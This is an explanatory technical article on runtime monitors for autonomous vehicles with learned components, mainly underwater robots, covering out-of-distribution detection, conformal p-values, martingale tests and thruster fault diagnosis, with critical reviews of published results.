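# Runtime monitoring and safe-action selection for autonomous vehicles with learned components

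## What runtime monitors do and why learned components need them

A runtime monitor is software that checks, while a vehicle is operating, whether the vehicle or one of its components is working as intended. Engineers add monitors to cars, ships, aircraft and underwater robots because these vehicles increasingly depend on learned components, which are pieces of software trained on data. Learned components can do tasks for which hand-written rules work poorly, such as finding a pedestrian in a camera image or a pipe in a sonar image, but they can also start to fail with no outward sign when conditions change. A monitor is meant to detect such failures in time to trigger an action that prevents harm and, where possible, lets the vehicle finish its task.

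The need for runtime monitoring is especially clear in autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs), which are untethered robots that carry out missions without a pilot. Suppose an AUV is following a pipe along the seabed, using a neural network to find the pipe in sonar images. The seabed changes and the network's output gets worse. Then a thruster loses part of its power. Nobody can take over, because radio hardly penetrates seawater and the support ship is out of range. The mission plan is unlikely to help either, because operators prepare inspection plans in advance and these plans cope badly with unexpected events (Aubard, Quijano and colleagues, 2024, *Mission Planning and Safety Assessment for Pipeline Inspection Using Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*).

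### One pass through the monitoring loop

In *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components*, Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues (2021) designed a simulated vehicle for nearly this situation, using a model of the BlueROV2, a small robot with six thrusters. Its software repeats a cycle at a fixed rate, for example once a second.

The cycle begins when the software receives sonar images, the command sent to each thruster, and the speed at which each thruster actually turns. From these it estimates the vehicle's operating status, which includes the vehicle's health, the reliability of its learned components, and how well its surroundings match the conditions it is approved for. One monitor checks how well the sonar input matches the data used to train the sonar network. A second neural network uses the commands and speeds to determine which thruster has weakened and by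 roughly how much. This network is also a learned component, so it has its own monitor.

The next consideration is risk, meaning how likely harm is and how bad it would be. Stojcsics and colleagues mostly used preset thresholds for this. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) instead updated its risk estimate during the mission, also for a simulated BlueROV2 tracking a pipe. When one thruster dropped to 60% efficiency, the estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 0.25.

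The vehicle's response depends on how severe the problem is. In the system of Stojcsics and colleagues, the vehicle slows to minimal forward speed when the sonar monitor's output starts to rise. If the output keeps rising, the software stops using the sonar network to estimate the pipe's position. If the vehicle detects no pipe for 120 seconds, it loiters until the pipe reappears. The delay is that long because stretches of the pipe are buried. If a horizontal thruster is mildly weakened, the software turns down the opposite thruster to match. If the thruster is badly damaged, the software switches off both it and its partner, and the vehicle continues on half its horizontal thrust.

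Last, the loop checks the result. In the ReSonAte run, the collision estimate fell to 0.15 after the software redistributed the thrust. Both figures come from a single simulated run, and Hartsell and colleagues called their underwater results preliminary, so the figures illustrate the mechanism but are weak evidence about real collision rates.

### Why testing beforehand does not settle the matter

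Developers test learned components heavily before release, but one limit on this testing is the number of possible inputs. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) gives a formula for how many different colour images a camera of only 256 by 256 pixels could produce, and the result has more than 470,000 digits. Nearly all of those images are random noise that no camera will ever record, but the meaningful ones still far outnumber the images in any test set.

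Relying on a good test score also assumes that most future data will resemble the data already collected. That assumption can fail when a vehicle moves to a new harbour or meets a new season. A high average score can hide specific failures. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a network that was tuned in training for the highest overall score and never learned one particular traffic sign.

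Test driving alone is not a practical way to establish that an autonomous vehicle is safe. *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), a briefing for prospective participants in a US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) programme, cites a RAND Corporation estimate that this traditional approach would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. Underwater vehicles gather experience even more slowly because they move slowly and surface rarely.

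Most classifiers output a confidence score with every answer, but a low score is an unreliable warning of error because the same training produced both the answer and the score. A network that has to assign every patch of a sonar image to one of a few known classes will often give a high score to something absent from its training data, because one of the classes has to score highest. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) note in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that neural networks are often excessively confident when they are wrong. They trained a network to mark the runway in images from a landing aircraft, and kept only the boxes with a confidence score above 0.695. About 13% of those boxes still failed to match the runway, by a fairly strict standard of overlap.

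Signals from deeper inside a network can fail along with it. When Dario and colleagues added heavy noise to the images, the detector made errors on about 82% of them, and a monitor that read its internal features caught only about one error in seventeen. A separate monitor, which measured simple image properties such as brightness and saturation, caught every error, but only by rejecting every image in the set. The result shows the value of a check that does not depend on the failing component, though it doesn't show that this monitor can distinguish images the detector gets wrong from those it gets right.

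### Four questions a monitor may answer

Monitors differ in what they look for, and a reassuring answer to one question says little about the others.

Some runtime monitors check whether the vehicle itself is healthy. Some subsystems report their own faults, but other faults show only in how the vehicle moves. IRVLab's *Unmonitored Fault Detection in an AUV Using Recurrent Neural Networks* describes Minnebot, a swimming robot whose flippers sometimes snap. Sensors for every possible break would be costly or impractical, so the group trained a network to infer a snapped flipper from its indirect effects. This is an example of fault detection and isolation, which means noticing that something has failed and identifying which part.

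An input is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the data on which a component was trained. Many monitors look for such inputs with conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares a new case with held-out calibration cases. Dario and colleagues stress that a network may handle some out-of-distribution inputs correctly and fail on some familiar ones, so they treat detecting actual model failures as a separate task.

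A runtime monitor can check whether the surroundings are within the approved conditions, called the operational design domain. For the runway detector, these included clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft inside a defined approach cone. Approved conditions can differ from those in the training data. When Dario and colleagues checked 12,212 training images from a public dataset against the cone, about 36% lay outside it. They removed those images; keeping them would have trained the detector on approaches it was not meant to handle.

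A monitor has to predict approaching hazards, because a sound vehicle with clear sonar, well inside its approved area, can still be heading for a rock. *The Assurance Monitor Pattern* (Duracz, Chandy and colleagues, 2020) describes a monitor that estimates the paths a drone may take over the next period and uses them to estimate the probability that it will enter a no-fly zone. Its output is to continue, change course, or get more data. The drone can sharpen the estimate by switching on its GPS receiver, but this uses energy, so it should do so only when the estimate is uncertain enough to warrant it. *BlueROV2 Autonomy*, from the Vanderbilt Institute for Software Integrated Systems, describes a similar check that runs continuously on the simulated underwater robot. If the commanded heading leads towards an obstacle or a forbidden zone, the vehicle makes an emergency stop and then rises straight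 to the surface.

### False alarms and missed detections

A monitor can raise an alarm when there is no real problem (a false alarm) or fail to raise one when there is (a missed detection). For cars, missed detections have worse consequences. Ellis and colleagues contrast a needless stop with a collision with a pedestrian. Under water, a missed detection can lead to the loss of the whole vehicle because, as IRVLab observes, an autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) that has not registered a small fault carries on as normal and may make the damage worse.

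Setting every monitor to be as sensitive as possible would let false alarms accumulate, and some can cause harm. Duracz and colleagues warn that needless corrections can destabilise a system that would otherwise have stayed safe. An autonomous underwater vehicle that surfaces unnecessarily loses hours of work and may come up among ships.

To quantify the trade-off between safety and availability in the runway experiment, Dario and colleagues measured three shares of all images for each monitor. Safety gain is the share on which the detector erred and the monitor rejected the result. Residual hazard is the share on which the detector erred and the monitor accepted the result. Availability cost is the share on which the detector was correct but the monitor rejected the result. The results below are for 2,212 ordinary test images.

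| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Approved conditions only | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Familiar input only | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Model failure only | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together the monitors caught nearly half of the detector's errors, but about three in four of their alarms were false. The monitors were deliberately simple, and some of the false alarms were for approaches outside the approved cone, which a designer might want to reject regardless of the detector's result. Even so, Dario and colleagues concluded that the monitors reduced availability too much for safety-critical use.

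### Safe for which vehicle, and at what cost to the mission

An alarm is useful only if the vehicle has something safe to do next. Many designs hand control to a fallback controller, which is simpler and better verified than the main one, but someone still has to decide what the fallback should aim for. Hartsell and colleagues name two simple choices, stopping a car and surfacing an underwater vehicle. Neither works in every case. An aeroplane needs speed to stay in the air, so it must keep flying until it reaches somewhere to land. An underwater vehicle beneath ice cannot surface directly and has to find its way back to open water with whatever battery and sensors it has left. Stopping is easier for a car, but it can be dangerous in a fast lane.

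The safest action can change within a single trip. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes a small test aircraft that stopped when something obscured its camera. Stopping was the safest response because the aircraft was taxiing, but half an hour later it would have been in the air and unable to stop. The safest action also depends on the vehicle's condition. The BlueROV2 has two vertical thrusters, and Stojcsics and colleagues chose not to compensate for a weak one by turning down the other, because the robot might then lack the thrust to surface. If the warning persists, the vehicle ascends. Their software also sends it home at the last moment when the battery has enough charge for the trip.

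Operators also need the vehicle to complete its mission. Vanderbilt Institute for Software Integrated Systems' *Assurance-based Learning-Enabled CPS* calls a system "safe" if it does no harm and "live" if it accomplishes its goals. An AUV that surfaces at the first odd sonar image may be safe, but it won't get its pipe inspections done. The graded responses in the monitoring loop, such as slowing down before giving up on the sonar, are attempts to keep both properties for as long as possible. Stojcsics and colleagues therefore evaluate their system on both, measuring how accurately it detects faults as well as how long the mission takes and how far the vehicle strays from its track.

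### DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme

Much of the early work on such systems came out of DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme. Its manager, Neema, used brakes to illustrate the gap the programme was set up to close. Engineers could provide safety assurance for ordinary electronic braking, but not for automatic braking that relies on a trained vision network. He planned three phases from 2018 to 2022, covering design and verification tools, runtime monitors, safety arguments that software would re-evaluate during operation, and vehicles for testing all of these.

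The targets were ambitious, though Neema labelled them illustrative. Monitoring was to add 50% to a system's normal use of computing resources in the first phase and only 10% in the last. The number of physical trials, then usually 10,000 to 100,000, was to fall by a factor of 1,000. Monitoring slowed processing considerably in at least one early case. In the car version of ReSonAte, which the programme helped to fund, the monitors barely raised the processor load but lengthened each processing cycle ninefold, from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds, on a powerful desktop computer. The risk calculation itself took 0.3 milliseconds.

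Neema's example vehicle was an autonomous surface ship that had to obey the collision rules at sea. The first phase's challenge problems were in the air, on land and under water, and DARPA reported progress on all of them in January 2020. For the air problem, teams from Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT worked with Boeing to have a taxiing aircraft follow the centreline of an airfield and avoid obstacles. On land, HRL Laboratories and an Army vehicle centre drove an off-road military vehicle around obstacles, using a learned component that separated the ground from everything else in its laser scans. Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an AUV that inspected seafloor infrastructure without a prior map, and DARPA credited the learned components with large savings in time and energy. The BlueROV2 software came from Vanderbilt's work in the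 programme.

DARPA's news release gives no rates for false alarms or missed detections, so it is better evidence that the tools ran on demonstration vehicles than of how well they worked. Neema said that important work remained before anyone could deploy the tools. He listed better coverage of hazards, robustness to changing environments and better responses in contingencies as work for the second phase. In 2023, Ellis and colleagues credited the programme with advances in formal verification and runtime monitoring, but thought the remaining gaps would stay hard to see until researchers worked out where such methods fit in ordinary systems engineering.

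## Detecting inputs that differ from the training data

The network that finds the pipe in an AUV's sonar images learned from images from particular sonars in particular waters. *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (2024) lists several reasons why later images may not resemble that training set, including changes in sonar brand, operating frequency and environmental conditions. Detecting such out-of-distribution inputs is also called anomaly, novelty or outlier detection (*Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, 2021). The monitor has to detect them without knowing the correct answer for any image, because nobody labels images during a dive.

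A typical monitor scores how unfamiliar each image is and compares that score with the scores of ordinary images. It combines the results over several frames before raising an alarm.

### Scoring unfamiliarity

The score is usually called a nonconformity score. In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) tested two such scores for self-driving cars. Each comes from an extra neural network that receives the same camera image as the monitored network.

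One of these extra networks is a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. Because it is trained only on the vehicle's training images, it should rebuild similar images well and others badly. The score is the squared difference between the original and rebuilt images. The compressed form is a probability distribution, so the software can sample from it several times to get slightly different rebuilt images, each with its own score.

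Autoencoders reconstruct fine detail poorly, and much of that detail has no effect on the monitored network's output. In one of Cai and Koutsoukos's simulated drives, the score rose as the car passed a speed-limit sign because the autoencoder reconstructed the sign badly. Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* proposes multiplying the reconstruction error by a saliency map, which estimates how much each part of the image contributed to the network's output. This should reduce false alarms from irrelevant detail, but it also makes the monitor depend on the component it is checking. If the network wrongly ignores a diver in the image, the saliency map will give the diver little weight.

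Deep support vector data description (deep SVDD) produces a distance instead of a rebuilt image. Engineers fix a point, called the centre, and train a network to map every training image as close to it as possible. The score for a new image is the squared distance between the network's output and the centre. Training could produce a network that maps every possible image to the centre, which would make the score useless. To prevent this, Cai and Koutsoukos used a network without constant (bias) terms or bounded activation functions, and set the centre to the average output before this training began. The network may still map unfamiliar images close to the centre, because the training set contains no such images and so nothing in training pushes them away.

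Other monitors measure how far an input's embedding is from the embeddings of the training data. An embedding is the list of numbers a network produces partway through processing an image, and the score can be the average distance to the closest few training embeddings. Cai and Koutsoukos rejected nearest-neighbour scores for their vehicles because the software would have to store the training data. An embedding also omits information the network has discarded, so two very different images can have similar embeddings. Null Space Analysis measures this loss by calculating how much of a layer's input the layer's weights cancel out. According to *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics*, the method's developers found that it beat two other detectors at recognising unknown objects in sonar images.

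An ensemble needs no model of the training data. Engineers train several networks for the same task from different random starting points, run them all on the new image, and use the spread of their answers as the score. This multiplies the computation required, and it fails when the networks agree on a wrong answer, which can easily happen because they usually share training data and often a design. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) cites two related schemes that detect novelty by voting or consensus, though both are for recognising human activities.

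A monitor can also check which neurons are active. For each class, it stores the on/off patterns that correctly classified training images produced in one of the network's late layers. During operation, it compares the new image's pattern with the nearest stored pattern for the predicted class and raises an alarm if too many neurons differ. If the training set is small, many legitimate patterns will be missing, which causes false alarms. Allowing more neurons to differ reduces false alarms, but the monitor then misses more unfamiliar images. On/off patterns also don't record how strongly each neuron responds. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) cites several monitors of this family, including one that instead stores boxes, which specify a range of values for each neuron.

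### From a score to a p-value

An autoencoder's score for a new sonar image, say 412, is high or low only relative to the scores of ordinary images. Conformal prediction makes this comparison. Before the mission, engineers set aside n ordinary images for calibration and compute a score for each. The autoencoder must not have been trained on these images, because it tends to reconstruct its training images unusually well, and comparing against those would make even ordinary new images look strange.

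If k of the calibration scores are at least as large as the new score, the p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (n + 1).

The new score and the n calibration scores make n + 1 scores in all. If the new image is of the same kind as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance that it is among the five largest of 100 scores is 5 in 100. The +1 in the formula's numerator counts the new score itself, so p is that score's place from the top divided by the number of scores. An ordinary image therefore gets a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. Ties can only raise p, so this limit still holds when they occur.

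For example, if 2 of 99 calibration scores are at least as large as the new score, then p = (2 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.03, and a monitor with a threshold of 0.05 raises an alarm.

Cai and Koutsoukos leave out the +1 and use k/n, which would give about 0.02 here. The difference is negligible with thousands of calibration images, but not with nine. An ordinary image has a 1 in 10 chance of scoring higher than all nine, which makes k/n zero and triggers an alarm at any threshold. The false-alarm rate is therefore at least 10%, whatever rate the designer chose. With the +1, the p-value is never below 0.1, so a monitor with nine calibration images never raises an alarm at a threshold of 0.05.

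The 5% limit is also an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. A single set of 99 independent images will often give a long-run rate of 3% or 7%. With 2,040 images, the number in Cai and Koutsoukos's braking experiment, the typical deviation is about half a percentage point if the images are independent.

The limit applies only to false alarms. A monitor that gave every image a random score would satisfy it, and would detect just 5% of unfamiliar images. How many unfamiliar images a monitor catches depends on the quality of the score. (Thruster diagnosis uses similar p-values, one for each possible fault, to calculate figures called credibility and confidence.)

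The counting argument assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the images would not change the probability of obtaining them. This is a weaker assumption than independence. For example, cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable, although each card affects what can come next. The assumption fails if all the calibration images come from summer and the vehicle dives in winter, which is the kind of failure the monitor is supposed to detect. But the assumption also fails when consecutive images resemble each other, as they do in any video, so a run of small p-values may not indicate that conditions have changed.

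### Combining evidence over time

A camera that records 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, about 1,800 of these would raise false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 0.001 would still leave 36 false alarms an hour. It would also require at least 999 calibration images and make real changes harder to detect. Operators of autonomous underwater vehicles can hardly tolerate more false alarms. In *Actuator Fault-Detection for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles Using Unsupervised Learning*, Kemp and Raanan (2018) report that many of these vehicles already have high false-alarm rates, which they attribute to hand-written health rules.

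A martingale test combines many p-values into one number, which acts like the stake of a gambler betting that the input is unfamiliar. The stake starts at 1, and at each frame the software multiplies it by ε × p^(ε−1), where the designer chooses ε between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, the factor is 0.5/√p, so a p-value of 0.03 nearly triples the stake and a p-value of 0.5 cuts it by about 30%. For familiar input, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The factor then averages exactly 1, so the gambler does not profit on average. Four p-values of 0.03 in a row raise the stake to about 69, and ten raise it to about 40,000.

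If the p-values are independent, Ville's inequality limits false alarms. On familiar input, the stake has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100, however long the vehicle operates. Cai and Koutsoukos avoid having to choose ε by averaging the stake over all values of ε from 0 to 1.

One practical problem is that the stake usually shrinks while nothing is wrong, even though its average stays at 1. With ε = 0.5, it typically falls to a few billionths after 100 ordinary frames, and the test would then react late to a real change. Cai and Koutsoukos deal with this differently for each score:

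- The autoencoder rebuilds each frame several times, and each rebuilt image gets a p-value. The software computes a fresh martingale from these p-values and adds its logarithm to a running total, minus a fixed amount per frame. The total can't fall below zero, and an alarm follows when it exceeds a threshold.
- Deep SVDD gives only one p-value per frame, so the software computes the martingale over a sliding window of the latest 5, 10 or 20 frames.

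Neither version preserves the guarantee. Ten images rebuilt from the same frame provide mostly the same evidence, but each one updates the martingale as if it were separate evidence. In the sliding window, consecutive frames are nearly identical, so if one ordinary frame happens to get a small p-value, the next few probably will too. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that over a long sequence the martingale would keep growing even on familiar input. They argue that within a short window the frames differ mainly by random noise and are therefore roughly exchangeable. This argument seems insufficient because the p-values compare the frames in a window, which all come from one drive, with calibration images from many drives.

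Their results suggest that this problem occurs in practice. For a window of 20 frames, they tried a threshold of 16 on the martingale's logarithm. If the p-values were independent and the logarithm is natural, fewer than one in 8 million ordinary frames would exceed this threshold. They recorded one false alarm in 108 ordinary drives, which is roughly 15,000 frames if their example drive was of typical length. Correlation between frames is the most likely explanation, though the +1 missing from their p-value formula may have contributed, since leaving it out allows p-values of zero. Engineers therefore have to measure the false-alarm rate of such a monitor, preferably on whole missions.

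### A driving evaluation and an underwater one

In Cai and Koutsoukos's main experiment, a simulated car approached a stationary car from about 100 metres away at 90 to 100 km/h. One network estimated the distance between the cars from camera images, and a second learned component used the estimate to brake. The training images included rain up to level 20 on the simulator's scale of 0 to 100. In 92 of the 200 test drives, the rain rose above level 20. The rain affected only the camera images, not the grip of the tyres. In one heavy-rain drive, the distance error, normally about half a metre, grew to almost 11 metres and the car crashed.

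The monitors detected the heavy rain in all 92 drives. The table gives the setting with the fewest false alarms for each score and each number of p-values combined.

| Score | P-values combined | False alarms in 108 drives | Average delay | Computing time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 0 | 0.99 s | 19 ms |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 0 | 0.93 s | 37 ms |
| Autoencoder | 20 | 0 | 0.92 s | 75 ms |
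| Deep SVDD | 5 | 1 | 1.04 s | 2 ms |
| Deep SVDD | 10 | 0 | 0.89 s | 2 ms |
| Deep SVDD | 20 | 0 | 0.66 s | 2 ms |

Deep SVDD looks like the better choice here. The autoencoder with 20 samples took 75 milliseconds per frame on a desktop computer with a graphics card, which was too slow to keep up with new frames arriving every 50 milliseconds.

These results are probably optimistic. The only change was rain in a simulator, and it affected the whole image. Cai and Koutsoukos chose their thresholds by searching for settings with a short delay, and they do not describe checking the choice on a separate set of drives. They also stopped each drive at the alarm, so the experiment does not show whether the warning came early enough to prevent a crash. At their initial speed, the cars travel about 26 metres in one second.

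The underwater evaluation, in *DINO-Explorer* (Jin, Lessa and colleagues, 2026), used 178 minutes of real video that a BlueROV2 recorded in the North Sea during surveys for restoring native oysters. Its purpose was different, though, because the aim was for an underwater robot to pick out the scientifically interesting moments of a survey, so that it could send those at full frame rate and the rest at a reduced one.

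One system uses DINOv3, a large pretrained vision network, to turn each frame into an embedding, and a small network predicts the next embedding from the previous 50. The prediction also uses an estimate of the camera's own motion, because a turn of the vehicle changes the whole image even when nothing new is in the scene. The score is the difference between the predicted embedding and the embedding of the frame the camera records. The system triggers when the score peaks 2.5 standard deviations above its recent average.

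Fifteen people reviewed the video, first without access to the system's output. The triggers covered 47.5% of the events on which these reviewers agreed, and only 11.8% of the triggers matched such an event. The reviewers then watched clips of the triggers they had not marked and could accept or reject each one. Counting the accepted triggers raised the coverage to 78.8% and the share of confirmed triggers to 56.8%. The first pair of figures is likely too low because people miss things in long videos, but the second may be too high because reviewers may be too willing to accept a clip that the system has already selected.

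Accounting for the camera's motion removed 45.5% of the false alarms, a useful result for any monitor on a moving vehicle. The prediction added less. The full system reached an F1 score of 62.2%, compared with 59.5% for simply comparing each embedding with the previous one. F1 combines the share of triggers that were correct with the share of events caught. Processing took 227 milliseconds per frame on a workstation graphics card, and Jin and colleagues have not yet deployed the system on a robot's onboard computer. They do not report the time between the start of an event and its trigger.

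This design would not work as a safety monitor without changes. The small network keeps learning during the dive, and the threshold adjusts to the last ten seconds of scores. This suits a search for sudden events, but if a lens fogged up slowly, the system would adapt to the foggy images and score them as normal.

In *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues show a monitor's output for the pipe-following task and mark the moments when the vehicle lost sight of the pipe, but they give no detection or false-alarm rates for the monitor.

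### Later and conflicting results

Applying the test to a forecast can reduce the delay. In *Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels*, Isaku, Sartaj and Ali (2025) trained one network to predict a vessel's motion up to 60 seconds ahead from the previous 60 seconds. They then used a second network, an autoencoder, to check whether the predicted motion was unfamiliar. They tested this on five simulated vessels, including two autonomous underwater vehicles, with added sensor noise, rudder errors and sudden currents.

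Their best results reached 99% on two measures. The first is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. The second is how often the detector is right about one class, familiar or unfamiliar, when its threshold is set so that it is right about 95% of the other. These are very good scores, but a detector making one decision a second would still raise between 36 and 180 false alarms an hour, depending on which class the 95% refers to. A vessel would need some way to combine the decisions over time.

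In *Spatio-Temporal Graph Neural Network for Autonomous Anomaly Detection in Underwater Glider Telemetry*, Kutin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used recordings from real missions by underwater gliders, which are slow AUVs that move by changing their buoyancy. Their method reached an F1 score of 0.986, the best of those they compared. They added the faults to the recordings artificially, so it is unclear how well the score would carry over to faults at sea.

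Results on real camera images are less encouraging than those from the braking experiment. Koutsoukos trained a detector on about 23,000 airport images of aircraft and ground vehicles, then tested whether it would flag images of people as unfamiliar. The detector combined an autoencoder with deep SVDD and reached an AUROC of only about 0.85. Much of the gap may be due to size, since a person takes up a small part of an airport image, whereas heavy rain changes nearly every pixel. Small unfamiliar objects are often more dangerous for a vehicle than changes that affect the whole image.

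### Unfamiliar inputs and actual failures

The main objection to all these monitors is that they detect unfamiliar inputs rather than failures, and the two do not always coincide. In Cai and Koutsoukos's second experiment, black lines painted on the road misled a self-driving network. Their monitor detected the lines in all 105 drives, but the car crashed in only 69, so 36 of the alarms were false if the aim was to predict crashes. They describe distinguishing the drives that end in a crash from those that do not as an open problem.

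*General Anomaly Detection of Underwater Gliders Validated by Large-scale Deployment Datasets* (2023) points out that an unexpected ocean current can make a healthy glider's motion look abnormal, and counts the resulting alarm as false.

The runway experiment by Dario and colleagues provides a more direct test. Among the images that the monitor for unfamiliar inputs rejected, the share with detector errors works out at about 21%, hardly more than the 20.2% for all the ordinary test images. An alarm from this monitor was therefore almost useless for telling whether the detector was wrong. For the monitor that looked for model failures, the share was about 38%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the first monitor, since ordinary test images include few unfamiliar ones. Still, it is evidence that many errors occur on familiar images and that a monitor for unfamiliar inputs will miss most of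 them.

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) concludes that monitors should watch for safety violations directly. This helps because the harm an error does depends on the situation. A distance estimate that is wrong by 11 metres matters little when the obstacle is 90 metres away but a great deal when it is 10 metres away. A forecast of the vehicle's path can take this into account, which no score computed from the image alone can do.

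A failure predictor usually has to learn from examples of failure, which are scarce for most vehicles and especially for AUVs. It is also a learned component with its own training data, so it may be unreliable on the inputs for which the vehicle most needs it, as the internal-feature monitor was on the noisy runway images.

The best remaining argument for out-of-distribution detection is that an alarm warns that the test results for the learned components, and for any failure predictor trained on similar data, may no longer apply. An alarm does not mean that the vehicle is about to crash, so a mild response is often appropriate, such as slowing down or relying more on another sensor. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* treats detection as one part of a larger monitor that also checks the sensors, the context, the data flow and the model's response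 time.

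## Diagnosing faults in the vehicle: thruster failure on an underwater robot

A monitor that checks whether sonar images look familiar gives no information about the robot's hardware. An AUV can receive ordinary images while a fishing net tightens around one of its propellers. Fault detection and isolation is used to find such problems. For thrusters, engineers usually also estimate how much thrust remains, because the right response depends on it. Thrusters are exposed to the water, and *Fault Diagnosis for Underwater Vehicles using Moving Horizon Estimation and Gaussian Processes* (Panetsos and Kyriakopoulos, 2026) lists wear, marine growth, corrosion and tangled debris among the reasons they lose power.

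Model-based diagnosis predicts how the vehicle should move and tests the difference between the prediction and the measurements. Learned diagnosis trains a classifier to recognise the sensor patterns that accompany each fault.

### Comparing predicted and measured motion

The difference between predicted and measured behaviour is called the residual. Panetsos and Kyriakopoulos tested a residual-based method on a real robot, a VideoRay Defender with seven thrusters, in a laboratory tank of about 6 by 4 metres. Their starting point is an equation of motion:

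inertia + drag + gravity and buoyancy = B·u + d

Here u is the list of forces commanded from the thrusters, and the matrix B converts them into forces and torques on the whole vehicle. The last term, d, is the force that the other terms don't account for. The software estimates d 25 times a second by finding the value that best fits the last 0.6 seconds of measured motion.

Even a healthy vehicle has some unexplained force, because the equation only approximates real drag and inertia. Panetsos and Kyriakopoulos therefore recorded more than 100,000 samples of fault-free operation and trained a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value together with its uncertainty, to predict d from the vehicle's recent motion. The residual r is the estimated d minus this prediction. If thruster j delivers only a fraction λ of its commanded force u_j, the residual should be close to

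r = (λ − 1) · b_j · u_j,

where b_j is the column of B that describes the thruster's position and direction. For example, if the software commands 20 newtons and 15 are missing along that thruster's direction, λ is 0.25. The direction of the missing force helps to identify the thruster. An idle thruster leaves no trace, because the residual is zero when u_j is zero.

For each horizontal thruster, the software finds the λ that best fits the last three seconds of residuals and computes a statistic for how much better this λ fits than the assumption of no fault. If any thruster's statistic exceeds 150, the software raises an alarm and identifies the thruster with the highest value as faulty. Panetsos and Kyriakopoulos chose this threshold from fault-free recordings. If the residuals were independent and the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates were accurate, a healthy thruster's statistic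 would exceed even 10 less than 0.2% of the time. The threshold probably has to be much higher because residuals a twenty-fifth of a second apart largely repeat the same error.

In the first trial, the method identified a dead thruster about two seconds after the failure. It also found the right thruster in the other four trials, which included losses of 50% and 75%. When Panetsos and Kyriakopoulos reanalysed one recording without the Gaussian process, several statistics exceeded the threshold before the fault began. These false alarms were about as large as the true one, so raising the threshold would not have helped much.

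Five trials in still water are a small sample. The method assumes that at most one thruster has failed and that no outside force is pushing the vehicle. The second assumption will often be wrong at sea, where a current can look like missing thrust. The computations also ran on a tethered computer with a powerful graphics card, which a small AUV could not carry.

A diagnosis can also improve the model of the vehicle's motion. *Online fault detection and model adaptation for Underwater Vehicles* (Fagogenis, De Carolis and Lane) presents an algorithm that identifies a thruster failure during operation and then corrects the equations of motion to account for it.

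### Classifying commands and speeds

Learned diagnosis needs examples of every fault it should recognise, but no equation of motion. Stojcsics and colleagues generated their examples by simulating a BlueROV2. Their network receives 13 numbers once a second: the command to each of the six thrusters, each thruster's rotation speed, and the commanded change of heading. It assigns them to one of 22 classes. One class is a healthy vehicle, and another covers a fault in either vertical thruster. The remaining 20 cover five levels of damage to each of the four horizontal thrusters. Efficiency below 50% counts as severe damage, each ten-point band between 50% and 90% is a separate level of mild damage, and anything above 90% counts as healthy.

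The data came from 349 simulated missions, which gave about 98,000 usable samples. Stojcsics and colleagues shuffled the samples, trained the network on 80% of them and tested it on the rest, where it was 92.6% accurate. This figure is probably too high, because samples from the same mission, often only a second apart, were in both the training and test sets. On new missions with sharper turns, accuracy fell to about 84%.

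The network also does not use data on how the vehicle moves. A propeller that has lost a blade might still turn at a normal speed while pushing less water, and a motion-based method could detect this more easily. The network's performance on a real BlueROV2 depends on whether real damage changes thruster speeds as it does in the simulator.

### Accepting or rejecting a diagnosis

If 16% of diagnoses are wrong, acting on all of them is dangerous because the vehicle can switch off healthy thrusters. Stojcsics and colleagues therefore added a monitor that assesses each diagnosis before the vehicle acts on it.

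The monitor uses a Siamese network, which converts the 13 inputs into an embedding of 16 numbers. Training moves embeddings of the same class closer together and those of different classes farther apart. The software stores only the average embedding of each class, called its centroid. To score how badly a new sample fits a class, it divides the distance to that class's centroid by the distance to the nearest other centroid. A sample at distance 1 from one centroid and 4 from the next nearest scores 0.25 for the first class and 4 for the second.

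Comparing these scores with those of the held-out samples gives each class a conformal p-value. The monitor then computes two figures:

- Credibility is the p-value of the class that the diagnosis network chose. A low value means that the sample fits this class unusually badly.
- Confidence is 1 minus the highest p-value among the other classes. A low value means that at least one other class is also plausible.

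If the chosen class has a p-value of 0.40 and the next best has 0.02, credibility is 0.40 and confidence is 0.98. An unfamiliar pattern, such as two thrusters failing together, might fit no class, in which case credibility would be close to 0 and confidence close to 1.

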